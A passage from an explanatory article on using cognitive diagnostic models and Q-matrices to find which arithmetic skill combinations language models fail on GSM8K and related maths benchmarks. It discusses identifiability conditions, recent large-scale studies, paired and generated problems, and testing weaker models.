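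*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) extends the result to cases where researchers must work out the Q-matrix from the answers. The same conditions are enough, and they imply that a test of K skills needs at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 questions, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 40 skills, this is only 47 questions.

The results also assume that, for every possible set of skills, some test takers have exactly that set. The table gives an estimate of which conditions GSM8K could meet under two definitions of skills: An and colleagues' 40 skills and the four operations.

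| Condition | 40 skills | Four operations |
|---|---|---|
| Enough problems | Yes (needs 47) | Yes (needs 7) |
| Three problems for every skill | Yes for common skills, uncertain for rare ones | Almost certainly |
| A problem that needs only that skill, for every skill | Unlikely | Probably |
| No two skills always together | Uncertain | Almost certainly |
| Every set of skills occurs among the models | No | Not among strong models |

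Studying skill combinations requires single-skill problems, which are hard to find in GSM8K because OpenAI asked for at least two steps in every problem. Some multi-step problems still need only one kind of operation, such as the one about Scotland's unmanned ruins (220 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 44). But a skill such as converting a percentage to a decimal is hardly ever the whole problem, since the solver must then use the decimal. Researchers could easily write single-step problems to fill these gaps.

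The last condition is much harder to meet. Forty skills can form 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) different sets, far more than the number of language models. Even with four operations, a model that can divide but not add is probably rare. Strong models have all four, so we can learn almost nothing from their answers about which problems need which operation. Gu and Xu's proof doesn't apply when some sets are missing. A method might still work then, but it would need a different justification.

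DINA also cannot represent a failure to combine skills. If a language model can subtract and can multiply but often fails when it must do both, DINA can only classify it as lacking one of the skills or treat the failures as slips. High slip rates on certain combinations might indicate trouble combining skills, but large numbers, confusing wording or a wrong answer key could also cause them.

The result also depends on the Q-matrix. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which applied DINA to physics tests, warns that a badly specified Q-matrix can produce wrong diagnoses. Experts have usually built these tables by hand, and *Curriculum Brain* (2026) calls this work the real barrier to using the method widely.

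### Diagnosing thousands of language models

Two recent studies avoided the manual work by using language models to help build the Q-matrix. Neither used GSM8K, but both show problems that a similar attempt on GSM8K might face.

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Xu and Gu fitted DINA to results on the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Math-Hard has the same number of problems, so the two sets are probably the same. They grouped the problems by the meaning of their questions and solutions, which gave 28 skills, and then used the models' answers to revise the skills assigned to each problem. For example, a problem about the shortest distance to a curve was first assigned only "range of functions", and the method added "solve equations".

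They could do this because they had results from 4,491 models and didn't need problems with identical combinations. But models that were estimated to have every skill a problem required still missed it about half the time. The average of a model's 28 skill estimates also ranked models almost exactly as their ordinary scores did (a correlation of 0.96), so the average added little information beyond the score.

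The researchers also dropped every problem that fewer than 5% of the models solved, which left 903 problems, and every model that solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left 2,765 models. Problems that nearly all models fail are as uninformative as the GSM8K problems that nearly all strong models solve.

Simulations in the same study suggest how many problems would be enough. With 15 skills, 1,000 problems and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method recovered the complete set of skills for about 96% of simulated models. With 30 skills, it did so for only about 60%. Increasing the number of models from 1,000 to 3,000 hardly helped, but doubling the number of problems to 2,000 raised the figure to 94%. Lowering the slip and guess rates to 20% raised it to about 98%, even with 1,000 problems.

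GSM8K has a suitable number of problems by this standard, but half of the simulated problems required only one skill. Few GSM8K problems do, so its results would probably be worse than those from simulations with the same number of skills.

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, took a similar approach with 3,811 models and 9,523 problems from five benchmarks. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills each problem needed, which produced 13,276 different names, more names than problems. A program then grouped the names by meaning into 100 skills. Three human annotators checked a sample of 780 skill-problem pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote.

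The statistical model allows degrees of skill instead of a simple yes or no. Retraining it from a different random start gave nearly the same estimates (a correlation of 0.96 for the average skill). On problems a language model hadn't been tested on, it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 81.7% of the time. The ordinary two-parameter item response model, which gives each language model a single ability, did so 86.2% of the time.

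The simpler method had an advantage in the comparison because it learned a separate difficulty for every problem, while *SkillEval* had to estimate difficulty from the text. Still, skill profiles have not yet been shown to predict individual answers better than a single number does. Their main advantages are that people can read them and that they apply to new problems, which the simpler method can't handle.

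### Merging similar combinations

The easiest remedy is to treat similar combinations as one. A researcher could ignore the order of the steps, count a repeated skill once, or use a shorter list of skills. A problem about a bill with two items and one about a bill with three would then count as the same combination.

If the skills are the four operations, and order and repetition are ignored, there are only 15 possible sets, with an average of 78 GSM8K problems each. That is far more than 15, 14 and 10. But a model that solves 95% of the 1,176 problems fails only about 59, so at most five sets could have ten failures each. For a model that solves 97%, at most three could.

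Adding problems from other benchmarks, as *SkillEval* did, gives more problems and more failures. Its 9,523 problems gave an average of 139 per skill, and some common skills had far more. But 36 of its 100 skills still had fewer than ten problems each, so many combinations of skills will also have few problems.

### Joining GSM8K problems in pairs

Another remedy is to use the chained pairs of GSM8K problems from *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, in which the second problem depends on the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two-thirds of those are female. The answer is six, which becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 6 × 4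 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

The researchers made 1,200 such pairs. For each pair, they replaced a number in a program that solved the later problem, then ran the program to get the new answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each changed problem, and the researchers flagged any problem where fewer than four solutions matched the program's answer. They also rewrote about a quarter of the questions by hand so that they made sense.

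Even if joining two problems adds no difficulty, a model that solves 95% of them on their own would fail about 117 of the 1,200 pairs, nearly double the 60 it would fail among 1,200 single problems.

Some of the shortfalls in 2024 were large. In each of four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times the more expensive model's, although the two often scored about the same on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the pairs. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions for longer, its GSM8K score kept rising while its score on the pairs began to fall.

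They also tested whether having two problems in one prompt simply distracted the models. Models solved the later problem nearly as well as usual when it didn't depend on the earlier one. When it did, they performed worse, even if they had answered the earlier problem correctly. They seem to have trouble using the earlier answer, which a test of separate skills would not reveal.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports similar failures in much simpler tasks, such as finding a book's author and then the author's year of birth. It counts the cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. This is more direct than multiplying average scores because it tests the steps and the combined question on the same examples. But the models had to answer without writing out the steps, whereas models solving GSM8K can write them out.

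Pairing problems provides more failures to study, but a pair's full skill combination is even less likely to occur twice, because two four-step problems make eight steps. Researchers could choose the pairs deliberately, for example by joining each of GSM8K's 61 unit-conversion problems to each of 100 percentage problems. That would produce 6,100 pairs of one kind, but from only 161 original problems.

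### Generating problems for chosen combinations

A program can generate as many problems as needed for each combination of skills. Covering the 70 combinations of four steps from five skills with 200 problems each would take 14,000 problems, which is easy for a computer. Covering all 123,410 combinations from 40 skills would take about 25 million, so researchers would have to choose the combinations that matter most.

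With the iGSM program, which Puduppully and colleagues used to test the steps of solutions, researchers can fix the number of operations in advance, so they don't need a language model to infer the structure afterwards. The manatee problem, for instance, counts as five operations because the solver must work out five quantities. Researchers can therefore vary problem length while keeping other features the same.

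iGSM itself is too narrow to replace GSM8K's stories, however, and its checker has a gap: it confirms that a step uses the right quantities but not that it combines them with the right operation. A model could add two numbers that it should have multiplied and still pass the check, though its final answer would usually be wrong. Anyone using such a program to study skill combinations would want to check the operations as well.

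A compromise is to start from human-written problems and change the numbers, as Apple's templates do. This quickly produces many problems for each skill combination, but if results on versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.3, 50 versions provide only about as much information as three separate problems. Ten stories with 20 versions each would provide about as much as 30 separate problems. A useful generator therefore needs many stories for each combination as well as many numbers for each story.

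### Testing weaker models

Weaker models fail often enough on GSM8K to be studied without new problems. A model that solves half of GSM8K needs only 20 problems of one kind to produce about ten failures, while a model that solves 95% needs 200. The item-level results from Hugging Face's leaderboard would be a reasonable place to try cognitive diagnosis on GSM8K.

Such a diagnosis would still describe only the weaker models. Testing more of them can't make up for a shortage of problems, as the simulations with 30 skills show. If 6,000 models try the 15 problems in GSM8K's largest group, their 90,000 answers are enough to estimate very precisely how hard those 15 problems are, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a new shopping-bill problem would be just as hard.
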